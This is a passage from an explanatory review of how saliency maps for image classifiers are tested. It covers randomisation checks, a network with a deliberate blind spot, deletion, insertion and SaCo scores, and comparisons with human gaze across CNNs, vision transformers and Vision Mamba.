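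In the label test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a network until it reproduced more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network has memorised them and does no better than chance on new images.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero as they pass back through the network, failed because its maps looked the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which incorporates guided backpropagation, also failed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The bird in a test photograph was still visible in its maps after several blocks of layers had become random, but the signs of the scores no longer matched the originals.

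The failure of Guided Grad-CAM casts doubt on the experiment in which people rated VGG-16 as more reliable than AlexNet, because they based their ratings on Guided Grad-CAM maps. If these maps barely depend on the weights, the raters were very unlikely to be responding to what the two networks had learned. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that doesn't depend on the weights may still reflect the network's architecture, so the raters may have been responding to differences between the architectures of VGG-16 and AlexNet.

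Grad-CAM passed, but that result depends on the measure of similarity. On SSIM (structural similarity), which compares local patterns of brightness, its maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. It passed because of its results on the other comparisons.

### Why an edge detector looks like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image, without using a network or training data. Adebayo and colleagues found that its output nevertheless looks strikingly like some saliency maps. In a photograph of a dog against a plain wall, most of the strong edges belong to the dog. A viewer who expects the network to rely on the dog will easily take those edges as confirmation.

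They also worked out how a network with random weights can produce edges. Suppose a network slides one filter of 3 by 3 weights across a grey image, sets the negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The slope of the output at a given pixel is

Σ_n a(n) w(n)

The sum is over the nine filter positions that cover the pixel. At position n, w(n) is the weight that falls on the pixel, and a(n) is 1 if the filter's result is positive and 0 otherwise. On an evenly lit wall, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so every pixel has the same slope. Along the dog's outline, some of the nine results are positive and others are not, so the slope differs from the wall's. The outline therefore appears in the map even though the filter has learned nothing.

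Methods that multiply the slope by the pixel's value can also show the object because of the pixel values themselves. In an image of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels have the value 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the network does, and only the digit can be highlighted.

### How far the result depends on the images and the network

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the weight test can fail a method unfairly. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit. A trained network should respond mostly to the digit, and a random network that roughly preserves the layout of the image might do the same. The two maps would then match even if the attribution method worked perfectly. ImageNet photographs raise the same concern because they often have one object in the centre. In causal terms, the task is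 a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the researchers use for the test.

They therefore designed tasks for which a correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to recognise the damaged ones. In another, they combined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from a fixed group of five classes. Guided backpropagation did well on both tasks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs.

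Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But the confounding can't fully explain the original result, since plain gradients changed on the same images and networks where guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation also failed on ordinary photographs, so the failure still matters to anyone who uses it on them. Yona and Greenfeld did not test Grad-CAM, and their evidence consists of example maps. They conclude more broadly that the weight test may be too weak to choose between methods, because both methods they tried pass it on a suitable task.

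The result of the weight test also depends on the network. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the test on three networks that draw boxes around objects, and rated the changes in the maps by eye for 15 detections. All four attribution methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another. On the third, Faster R-CNN, the two versions of guided backpropagation scored 1 and the two versions of Integrated Gradients scored 5.

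Guided backpropagation has an advantage on the detector where every method scored 7, because that network has no ReLUs. The method discards negative slopes at ReLUs, so without them it is the same as the plain gradient. Standard ViTs use a different unit, GELU, instead of ReLUs, so results for guided backpropagation on CNNs may not apply to ViTs.

There is less evidence from ViTs, which Adebayo and colleagues did not test. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention weights of a small ViT from the last layer backwards and found that this destroyed the maps from the new method it proposed. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomised ten layers of a network and measured the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the old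 and new maps, so a map that turned into its own negative would count as unchanged.

Grad-CAM's pass on Inception v3 is therefore weak evidence about Grad-CAM on a ViT, where the name refers to the many procedures that Wall and colleagues catalogued. Each procedure would need its own test.

### A network with a known blind spot

It is usually hard to show that a map is wrong, because nobody knows which pixels the network used. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) avoided this problem by building a network that cannot use the bottom of the picture. They removed a late pooling step from VGG-16 and kept a last convolutional grid of 14 by 14 cells. They permanently set to zero all the weights that connect the bottom nine rows of this grid to the next layer.

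Each cell in the upper five rows draws on a wide patch of the photograph, so the network can still use many pixels below those rows. Only the bottom 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, have no effect on the output. The mask reduced accuracy only slightly. The right label was among the network's five best guesses for 87.0% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

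For the test, Taimeskhanov and colleagues made two sets of 100 pictures, each showing two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blind area. They joined slices of real photographs for one set and used an image generator for the other. They then compared the strength of each map in the blind area with its strength overall:

μ = 100 × ‖map in the blind area‖ / ‖whole map‖

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map would score 0.

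| Method | Joined photographs | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

All the methods in the table are related to Grad-CAM. The figures are not shares of the highlighted area. A map with the same value everywhere would score about 49 (100 × √(54/224)), so Grad-CAM does much better than a uniform map and Eigen-CAM does slightly worse. Still, Grad-CAM regularly marked an animal that could not have affected the answer.

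Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved a theorem about a much simpler CNN, with one convolutional layer, a pooling step and one linear layer. The theorem assumes that the network has more than 20 filters and that its weights are random, except that the linear layer ignores the bottom half of the grid. Averaged over many such networks, the Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image is not completely black, including in the half that the network ignores.

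The last step of Grad-CAM helps explain this result. With random weights, the total at a cell in the ignored half is as likely to be positive as negative. Grad-CAM then sets the negative totals to zero, which leaves a positive average. The theorem covers only untrained networks with a single linear layer, but the experiment shows that the error can remain after training.

### Averaging gradients and multiplying cell by cell

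Grad-CAM marks the blind area because it averages slopes across cells. Suppose a feature has the value 3 in two cells, with a slope of 1 in the left cell and 0 in the right cell, which the network ignores. Grad-CAM multiplies both values by the average slope, 0.5, so both cells get 1.5 on the map.

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, leave out the averaging and multiply each value by the slope in its own cell:

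M(i) = max(0, Σ_k ∂S/∂A_k(i) × A_k(i))

In the example, this gives (3, 0), which is correct. If a single linear layer turns the last convolutional grid into class scores, HiResCAM provably highlights exactly the cells that raise the score. For networks like ResNet, which average each feature map before the linear layer, HiResCAM and Grad-CAM produce identical maps. For networks with several layers after the grid, such as VGG-16, neither method has this guarantee.

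In the blind-spot experiment, HiResCAM scored 0 because the slopes in the bottom nine rows are exactly zero. But its maps were blank over 61% of the image, although the network ignores only 24%. The other 37% contains pixels that can affect the output through cells further up. HiResCAM misses them because, although it avoids the averaging, it still treats each cell as representing only the piece of the photograph directly beneath it.

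People tended to find the less faithful map more convincing. Draelos and Carin altered a ResNet so that it ended in a single linear layer without averaging, which makes HiResCAM provably correct for it and Grad-CAM only approximate. They showed 42 online workers both maps for 250 image-class pairs. For most classes, the workers more often judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the object. For sofas, 80% of answers favoured Grad-CAM's focus and 13% favoured HiResCAM's. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects, scoring 31.8 to HiResCAM's 29.1.

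A researcher who chose between the two methods by looking at the pictures, or by measuring overlap with the object, would therefore have picked the wrong one. Draelos and Carin conclude that researchers should not use this overlap to judge whether an explanation is correct, because a network may be using the water around a boat to identify it.

The same arithmetic applies to ViTs whenever the user averages slopes over the patches. If no other token in a ViT could draw on the bottom rows of patches, the slopes for those patches would be exactly zero. Grad-CAM could still highlight them, because it would apply weights averaged over the other patches. Taking the weights from the CLS token would not help, since those weights also don't depend on whether a given patch affects the score. Multiplying each patch's activations by its own slopes would leave the unused patches dark.

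Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured the error only in a CNN, so their figures do not show how large it is in a trained ViT. The proof for HiResCAM also does not apply to a standard ViT, because attention and an MLP come between the patch tokens and the classifier. Removing the averaging in a ViT would fix one known error but would not make the map exact.

### Deletion and insertion

Perturbation tests don't need a specially built network. In a deletion test, the researcher covers the pixels of an image in steps, starting with those the map scores highest, and records the probability of the predicted class at each step. The deletion score is the area under this curve, so a lower score is better. If covering successive quarters of the image lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, the score is about 0.24. With a worse map, the probability might fall from 0.9 to 0.8, 0.7, 0.4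 and 0, which gives a score of about 0.59.

An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the pixels in the same order. A good map should make the probability rise quickly, so a high score is better.

A map that ranks pixels at random should get equal insertion and deletion scores on average, provided both tests use the same filler for missing pixels. Both tests then go through the same kinds of partly covered images, but in opposite directions. A map that beats chance should therefore have a higher insertion score than deletion score.

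The main difficulty with both tests is that half-covered images look nothing like the photographs the network trained on. If the probability of "boxer" falls after someone paints grey squares over the dog's face, the squares may have hidden evidence the network needed, or the network may be reacting to the squares themselves. The results also depend on the filler used to cover the image. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared attribution methods on a ViT using nine fillers and 6,000 maps. The ranking by deletion score changed too much with the filler to be reliable. The ranking by insertion score was somewhat steadier, though less steady than on a CNN.

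### Retraining on the covered images

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes a remedy called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The researcher covers the highest-scoring pixels in every image, trains a new network on the covered training images and measures its accuracy on the covered test images. Because of the retraining, covered images are familiar to the network. If accuracy falls further than it does after covering random pixels, the map highlighted pixels that carry information about the label.

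If accuracy does not fall after retraining, the removed pixels may have been useless, or the image may contain the same information elsewhere. For example, a network trained on images with the dog's left ear removed can learn to use the right ear. The retrained network is also a different network from the one the saliency map was made to explain. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) points out that ROAR measures which inputs matter for accuracy in general, not which ones mattered to a particular prediction.

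The shape of the covered area can also affect the score. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), Grad-CAM did slightly better on ROAR than the method the paper introduces. The researchers suspected that this was because Grad-CAM's maps are smoother. When they blurred their own maps, the difference disappeared. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also warns that the scores partly reflect the structure of the data and the geometry of the mask, as well as the quality of the map. For instance, if the covered pixels form the outline of a dog, the new network could learn to recognise the outline, and accuracy would stay high even though the pixels that mattered are gone.

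### SaCo and the comparison with random maps

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, object that deletion tests cover pixels cumulatively. In an image of an elephant, for example, the test has already covered the elephant by the time it reaches the sky, so it never measures the effect of the sky on its own. The test also uses the order of the saliency scores but ignores their size.

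Their alternative, SaCo (Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient), sorts the pixels by score into groups of equal size, usually ten. It replaces each group in turn with the image's average colour, restoring it before replacing the next. Then, for every pair of groups, it checks whether the group with the higher total score caused at least as large a drop in probability. If so, it adds the difference between the two totals to the map's result. Otherwise, it subtracts the difference. Dividing the result by the sum of all the differences gives a value between −1 and 1, with higher values indicating a more faithful map.

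Suppose three groups have totals of 6, 3 and 1, and covering them lowers the probability by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, respectively. The two pairs that include the top group are in the right order, so the differences between their totals, 3 and 5, are added. The other pair is in the wrong order, so its difference, 2, is subtracted. The coefficient is (3 + 5 − 2) / (3 + 5 + 2) = 0.6.

A random map should score 0 on average, and it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. But on four common cumulative measures, random maps did about as well as several attribution methods and sometimes better. In one example, covering the top 30% of the pixels cut the predicted class's probability by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by a good method, by raw attention or at random. The four measures also contradicted each other. Integrated Gradients ranked best on the three that cover the highest-scoring pixels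 first, and worst on the one that covers the lowest-scoring pixels first.

The table gives average SaCo scores on ImageNet for three ViTs and some of the ten methods. ATTCAT is another method that combines attention with gradients.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Relevance propagation with gradients (Chefer and colleagues, 2020) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
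| ATTCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Grad-CAM was only a little better than chance. Wu and colleagues used the version from Chefer and colleagues, which weights the last layer's attention matrices, so the result does not cover maps made from token features.

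They also tried combining the last layer's attention and gradients differently, which scored 0.38, compared with 0.11 for Grad-CAM. Both methods use much the same numbers. The variant appears to be the 2021 method of Chefer and colleagues restricted to one layer. If so, it multiplies each attention weight by its own gradient, while Grad-CAM first averages the gradients over the patches. We would expect this gap if averaging harms the map in ViTs as it does in the masked CNN, but other details, such as when negative values are set to zero, may also contribute.

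One weakness of SaCo is that its ranking depends on the number of groups. When there are five groups, ATTCAT is level with raw attention, but when there are twenty, it nearly ties for first place. SaCo also assumes that covering one group alone reveals that group's effect. This fails when the network can recognize the dog from either ear. If the ears fall into different groups, covering one has little effect, so a map that correctly marks both will lose points.

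Deletion and insertion scores are more informative when researchers report a random map's score too. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) does this for 2,000 images and finds that a relevance-based map beats a random one by 0.20 on insertion for an ordinary ViT. Insertion can therefore distinguish a good map from a random one, at least for that network and when black replaces the missing pixels.

### Recent tests on vision transformers

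Gradients seem to help in other tests too. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) covered the 196 patches of a ViT's input one at a time, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest score up, and took the difference between the areas under the two resulting curves. A random order would give about zero. On ImageNet, attention rollout scored 0.27, relevance propagation 0.34, AGCAM, which combines attention with gradients, 0.37, and the paper's own method 0.38. On images that each contained two classes of object, rollout fell to 0.15, while the other three scored between 0.40 and 0.46. One would expect rollout to do worst on such images because it produces the same map for every class.

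*Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (Barekatain and Glocker, 2025) compared Grad-CAM with a gradient-based version of rollout on four transformers. The table shows the results for photographs of blood cells. DeiT and DINO are ViTs with different training, and Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

| Network | Grad-CAM, deletion | Grad-CAM, insertion | Rollout, deletion | Rollout, insertion |
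|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| DeiT | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| DINO | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Swin | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

They write that Grad-CAM consistently did better, but their results do not support this. Across the first dataset and a second one of breast ultrasound images, Grad-CAM won ten of the sixteen comparisons, tied one and lost five. On deletion, it lost for both ViT and Swin in both datasets.

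For ViT and Swin in the table, Grad-CAM's deletion score is also higher than its insertion score. If both tests used the same filler, its maps ranked the pixels worse than chance. For DINO, a ViT similar in design to the first, its maps were far better than chance. The choice of layer may partly explain the difference.

A comparison of lung-cancer classifiers shows that a general verdict on Grad-CAM may rest on little evidence. In *Seeing Isn't Always Believing*, Panboonyuen (2026) trained five networks on 1,190 CT images from 110 patients to tell normal scans from benign and malignant growths.

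| Network | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Vision transformer | 89% |
| DenseNet-161 | CNN | 88% |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 85% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 83% |

The abstract states that Grad-CAM works for most of the CNNs and is much less faithful for the ViT, but the results section describes nearly the opposite. Based on ten example scans, Panboonyuen finds that the ViT's maps mark the tumours most precisely, while DenseNet-161's maps often mark the edges of the image and ResNet-101's are scattered. In one normal scan, the ViT's map marked the background.

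The paper defines three measures that might have answered this question but reports no values for them. Two of them are also flawed. One divides the overlap between the map and the tumour by the size of the tumour, so a map that highlighted the entire scan would get a perfect score. The other darkens each pixel in proportion to its score and records the drop in the class's output, so the same map would turn the whole scan black. The reported accuracies measure how well the classifiers perform, but the paper has no measurement of faithfulness for any of the five.

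*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, applied 13 attribution methods to eight networks and 1,000 images. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, tests whether the total score of a random set of pixels predicts how much the output changes when those pixels are altered. The methods' results on this measure hardly differed. But the researchers altered only 224 pixels at a time, less than half a percent of the image, which may have been too few to change the output much. They limit their conclusion to that setting.

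They also measured how much a map changes when the image changes slightly. Grad-CAM scored 0.27 on ResNet-50 and 1.94 on ViT-B/16, where lower is steadier. Attention rollout scored 0.09 on the ViT. A steady map is not necessarily accurate, since a blank map would not change at all. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* also makes this point, based on its own results.

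The same paper reports that a small ViT with rollout had less than half the deletion score of two families of CNN. This comparison involves different networks as well as different maps. The ViT's probability fell almost to chance once 40% of the pixels were removed, and a network that breaks down easily will get a low deletion score with almost any map. Separating the two effects would require a random map's score on each network.

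### What it takes to pass

Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. A program could pass both tests by using a network's weights to seed a random-number generator and then drawing random blotches, because any change to the weights would produce new blotches. Passing shows only that the map depends on the network somehow, and a failure is more informative, at least on images where a trained and an untrained network should have different maps.

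A method that does not highlight a blind area has avoided one definite error on one network. It may still miss areas the network uses, as HiResCAM did, and even a map with a single bright pixel outside the blind area would pass. Failing is again more serious than passing is reassuring, because a highlight on pixels that have no effect can't be blamed on the choice of filler or similarity measure.

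Good deletion, insertion or SaCo scores are the most direct evidence of the three, because they come from changing the image and running the network itself. They show that the highlighted pixels tend to matter more than others when replaced with a particular filler. They do not establish that the map shows how the network's output would respond to small changes, which the impossibility theorem shows can be quite different from its response to removal.

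All these scores are also averages over many images, while a person reading a heatmap usually has only one. Grad-CAM's score for the blind area averaged 22.7 with a standard deviation of 13.4, so some maps were nearly clean and others much worse. Anyone with access to the network can check a single map by covering the highlighted region with several different fillers, covering other regions of the same size and shape, and comparing the drops in the class score.

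## How saliency maps are compared with people and between models

Researchers measure how well a saliency map agrees with people by comparing it with a record of where people looked or what they marked in the same image. They choose the kind of human record, a way of turning the two maps into one score, and a baseline for that score. Each of these choices, as well as the attribution method, can change which network seems most similar to people.

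### What each kind of human record contains

An eye-tracker records the position of a viewer's gaze many times a second. Software picks out the fixations, which are the pauses when the eyes stay in one place, and blurs each one into a soft spot. It then adds up the spots to make a heatmap, often giving longer fixations more weight. The heatmap shows where people looked, which isn't necessarily where they found the answer, because people also glance around a new picture to find out what is in it.

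Where people look depends on their task. In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 49 students looking at photographs of people. One group described the scene, and the other said what a person in it was paying attention to. The rank correlation between the two groups' average gaze maps of the same photograph was 0.66, so a model map that matched one group perfectly would match the other only moderately well.

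The comparison also depends on who the viewers are. Sirotkina (2026), in *Human versus Computer Vision*, analysed eye-tracking collections covering 27,384 people and found that different groups look at much the same places but for different lengths of time. Museum visitors aged 75 or older spent about 23% more time per fixation than those aged 19 to 34. Children aged 3 to 6 spent 6% of their fixation time on text, compared with 22% for young adults. If a human map gives longer fixations more weight, it will differ with the age of the volunteers.

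Click games record which parts of an image people believe are important for recognising an object. In Clicktionary, one player uncovers parts of a photograph while a second player, who sees only those parts, tries to recognise the object as fast as possible. ClickMe replaces the second player with a neural network, which makes data much easier to collect. In *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022) had ClickMe maps for 196,499 ImageNet photographs but Clicktionary maps for only 200. Each pixel's value in a map is the probability that a player clicked it. Players favoured animals' faces and the working parts of tools, such as the blade of a shovel.

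These maps suit the argument from human agreement better than gaze data do, because the players were trying to mark what identifies the object. But a ClickMe player's partner is VGG-16, so players may learn which parts help VGG-16 recognize the object, rather than which parts would help a person.

Boxes and outlines drawn by people are the simplest record, since each pixel is either inside or outside. But a box around a dog also contains some carpet, and it gives the muzzle and the flank the same value. Researchers also cannot assume that hand-drawn marks are interchangeable with gaze data. When Dowling and colleagues trained iris-scanner networks on each, only the gaze data helped.

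### How far people agree with one another

People differ, so no map can match all of them perfectly, and researchers often report a network's score as a percentage of a human ceiling. Christian and colleagues used the average rank correlation between pairs of participants as the ceiling, which was 0.27 for one task and 0.25 for the other. Fel and colleagues instead split the ClickMe players into two random halves, averaged each half's maps and correlated the averages. The mean correlation over 1,000 such splits was 0.66.

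These two kinds of ceiling are not comparable, because averaging removes individual quirks. Suppose that each person's map consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise, and that any two people's maps correlate at 0.25. The averages of two groups of 11 people would then correlate at

(11 × 0.25) / (1 + 10 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

The same 22 people thus give a ceiling of 0.25 by one method and 0.79 by the other.

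The ceiling from pairs is also lower than the best score a model could get. Under the same assumptions, a noise-free map of the shared pattern would correlate with each person at √0.25 = 0.5, which is twice the ceiling. A network that reaches 89% of such a ceiling therefore scores less than half as high as the best possible map.

### Overlap, correlation and Jensen-Shannon similarity

To compare a saliency map with a box, researchers usually pick a threshold and treat everything above it as highlighted. They can then divide the area of overlap by the combined area, as Bang and colleagues did, to get the intersection over union. Two related measures are the share of the highlighted region inside the box and the share of the box that is highlighted.

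Suppose the box covers 20 patches. If a map highlights only 10 patches, all inside the box, its intersection over union is 0.5 because it covers half of the box. If a map highlights 80 patches, including all 20 in the box, its intersection over union is only 0.25, even though it covers the whole box. Changing the threshold can turn one kind of map into the other.

Correlation can be computed without a threshold. Pearson correlation is high when two maps rise above their own averages in the same places and by proportional amounts. It doesn't change if one map is made fainter or has a constant added to it. Rank correlation uses only the order of the values.

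Jensen-Shannon similarity treats the maps as two ways of distributing a fixed total over the image. After rescaling both maps, P and Q, so that each adds up to one, the user computes their average, M = (P + Q)/2, and then

JSS = 1 − ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) − ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that do not overlap at all.

The table shows two pairs of maps with four cells each.

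| First map | Second map | Pearson correlation | Jensen-Shannon similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) | 0 | 0.985 |
| (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.28, 0.24, 0.24, 0.24) | 1 | 0.87 |

In the first pair, the maps differ from their average value of 0.25 by (0.05, −0.05, 0.05, −0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, −0.05, −0.05). Multiplying these cell by cell and adding the products gives zero, so the correlation is zero. But M is (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2), which is close to both maps, so each of the two sums in the formula is only about 0.0145 and the similarity is about 0.985. The similarity is high because both maps are nearly flat, while the correlation is zero because their raised cells overlap only as much as chance would predict.

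In the second pair, both maps peak in the first cell, and one is a fainter version of the other. They correlate perfectly, but their Jensen-Shannon similarity is lower than that of the unrelated pair.

Some measures use the points people fixated instead of a heatmap. Knights used five measures, including normalised scanpath saliency, which rescales the model's map to a standard spread and averages its values at the fixated points.

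### Blank maps and centred maps

A similarity of 0.8 means little unless we know what a map with no information about the network would score. The simplest such map is uniform. If the human map is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), a uniform map with 0.25 in every cell scores 0.993, higher than the 0.985 of the first map in the table.

This follows from what a zero correlation means. Write u for the value of each cell in a uniform map. Then

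Σ(P − Q)² = Σ(P − u)² + Σ(Q − u)² − 2 Σ(P − u)(Q − u)

If the correlation is zero or negative, the last term can't reduce the total. The human map Q is then at least as close to the blank map as to the model's map P, measured by squared differences. Jensen-Shannon similarity doesn't follow this rule exactly, but it behaves similarly when both maps are nearly flat.

It can also score a precise map below a blank one. If people's gaze is spread evenly over half the image, a blank map scores 0.69, while a map covering only a tenth of that half, and nothing outside it, scores 0.24.

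Christian and colleagues found nearly blank maps at the top of their ranking. They trained four captioning models, each combining a CNN or a ViT with a text generator that was either an LSTM (an older type of network that processes text in sequence) or a transformer. They then compared the weights that the text generators gave to parts of the image with people's gaze. The LSTM models reached 81–89% of the human ceiling and the transformer models 47–74%, even though each transformer was scored on the one of its 32 heads that agreed best with people.

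However, the LSTM models spread their attention almost evenly over about 195 of the 196 image regions, while people concentrated theirs on the equivalent of 18 to 26. The models' maps also changed less between the two tasks than people's gaze did. Rank correlation doesn't reflect how even the maps are, because it compares only the order of the regions, and tiny differences in weight are enough to set that order. The order contains information, but not much that requires a captioning model. When the task was to describe the scene, a standard formula that marks the parts of an image that differ from their surroundings agreed with people about as well as the best of the four models.

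A second baseline is a blob in the middle of the picture. People tend to look near the centre whatever an image shows, and photographers tend to put the subject there. Sirotkina tested six programs that predict gaze, which are not attribution methods but face the same problem. The score was the probability that a map ranks a place someone looked at above a comparison place, so 0.5 is chance. For news images that people viewed at home, a central blob scored 0.715, while the best of the six programs scored 0.692.

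Sirotkina then took the comparison points from gaze on other images, which is also drawn towards the centre. The blob's score fell to 0.502, and the four neural networks among the programs scored between 0.534 and 0.543. A map made from other viewers' gaze on the same image scored only 0.547. Most of the original agreement therefore came from people's habit of looking at the middle rather than from the content of the picture.

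Fel and colleagues used the average of all ClickMe maps as a baseline. This average map is also brightest near the centre, and it is the same for every photograph and network. Only 42 of the 84 networks they tested agreed with people better than it did.

### Three architectures and three gaze datasets

Stefani and colleagues, whose X-ray results appeared at the start, compared ResNet-50, a base-sized ViT and Vision Mamba, which reads the patches as a sequence and passes along a running summary instead of using attention. None of them had gaze data in training. The human maps came from quite different situations:

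| Images | Classification task | Whose gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 200 species | 25 people with no special knowledge of birds, who had just compared two similar species |
| Chest X-rays | Normal, pneumonia or heart failure | One radiologist |
| Faces | Seven emotions | 20 people looking freely for three seconds |

The next table gives the main results on test images, with Jensen-Shannon similarity to human gaze first and Pearson correlation second. Score-CAM resembles Grad-CAM but weights each feature map by running the network on a masked image instead of using gradients. The ViT maps use Chefer and colleagues' relevance propagation, and the Vision Mamba maps use a version of relevance propagation made for that design. "Frozen" means only the classifier and the CLS token were trainable.

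| Network and method | Birds | Chest X-rays | Faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 0.61, 0.74 | 0.55, 0.15 | 0.62, 0.68 |
| ResNet-50, Score-CAM | 0.57, 0.69 | 0.74, 0.35 | 0.63, 0.71 |
| ViT, relevance propagation | 0.54, 0.60 | 0.48, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| Frozen ViT, relevance propagation | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.65, −0.04 | 0.44, 0.28 |
| Vision Mamba, relevance propagation | 0.34, 0.13 | 0.82, −0.01 | 0.36, −0.11 |

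On X-rays, freezing the ViT raised the similarity between its saliency maps and radiologists' gaze, but lowered its accuracy and the maps' correlation with gaze, which fell from 0.16 to −0.04. Stefani and colleagues conclude that freezing makes the explanations of medical images more meaningful, despite the lower accuracy. The correlation contradicts this, because when it is zero or below, a blank map is closer to the radiologist's gaze than the network's own map, at least in squared differences. On birds and faces, freezing lowered both similarity and correlation.

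Vision Mamba is a more extreme case. Its X-ray maps had the highest similarity of all, 0.82, but a correlation of about zero, and it was the least accurate network, at 63.6%. Stefani and colleagues interpret these scores to mean that the maps highlight the right region but with the wrong strengths within it. But two nearly flat maps can produce the same combination of scores, as in the worked example, where the raised cells overlap no more than chance would predict. Stefani and colleagues also describe the Vision Mamba maps as highly localised, which is hard to reconcile with a similarity of 0.82 to a radiologist's gaze unless much of each map's total lies in a faint background that a rescaled heatmap would hide.

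The score of a uniform map on the same X-rays would probably settle the question, but Stefani and colleagues don't report it. They also don't report a centred baseline or a human ceiling. The X-rays had only one reader, so nobody could compute a ceiling for them.

A centred baseline would be most useful for the faces. People looked mainly at the nose and around the eyes, while ResNet-50's maps were strongest around the mouth and cheeks. The correlation between the two was still 0.68, perhaps largely because all these features are near the middle of a portrait.

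It is also unclear how much of any difference in the table comes from the architecture. Each type of network has its own attribution method, and on X-rays, switching from Grad-CAM to Score-CAM raised ResNet-50's similarity from 0.55 to 0.74 without changing the network or its predictions. That change was larger than the one from freezing the ViT. The ResNet-50 maps also start from a 14 by 14 grid and the ViT maps from a 28 by 28 grid. Coarser maps are smoother after enlargement, which may help them match blurred gaze maps. Stefani and colleagues also trained the networks differently, freezing nearly all of Vision Mamba but training the main ViT in full.

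They also compared the networks with each other. ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps correlated with the ViT's maps, which came from a different attribution method, at 0.74 on birds, 0.70 on faces and 0.22 on X-rays. A bird photograph usually has one obvious subject, so two networks can easily produce similar maps. On X-rays the two networks were about equally accurate (78.5% and 81.3%) despite the low correlation, so they may rely on different signs of disease. Or the two attribution methods may disagree more when there is no single object to highlight. Applying one method to both networks, or several methods to each, would help separate these explanations. Vision Mamba's maps barely correlated with either network's (at most 0.16).

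Differences between two networks' saliency maps did not predict whether combining the networks would improve accuracy. ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba had unrelated maps on both faces and X-rays. Adding their probabilities raised accuracy on faces to 99.3%, from 96.3% and 97.2% for the networks alone. On X-rays, the same combination was only 64.5% accurate, far below ResNet-50's 78.5%.

### When the attribution method changes the ranking

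A smaller workshop study, *Shared Interest...Sometimes* (Morrison, Mehra and Perer, 2023), did apply the same methods to every network. It used two CNNs, two transformers and 100 ImageNet photographs on which people had marked the important areas. The maps were made with Grad-CAM and XRAI, a gradient-based method that scores whole regions of an image. The table shows the average intersection over union between the maps and the areas people marked.

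| Network | Type | XRAI | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B6 | CNN | 0.221 | 0.189 |
| ResNet-101 | CNN | 0.197 | 0.216 |
| CaiT | Transformer | 0.082 | 0.101 |
| Swin | Transformer | 0.079 | 0.264 |

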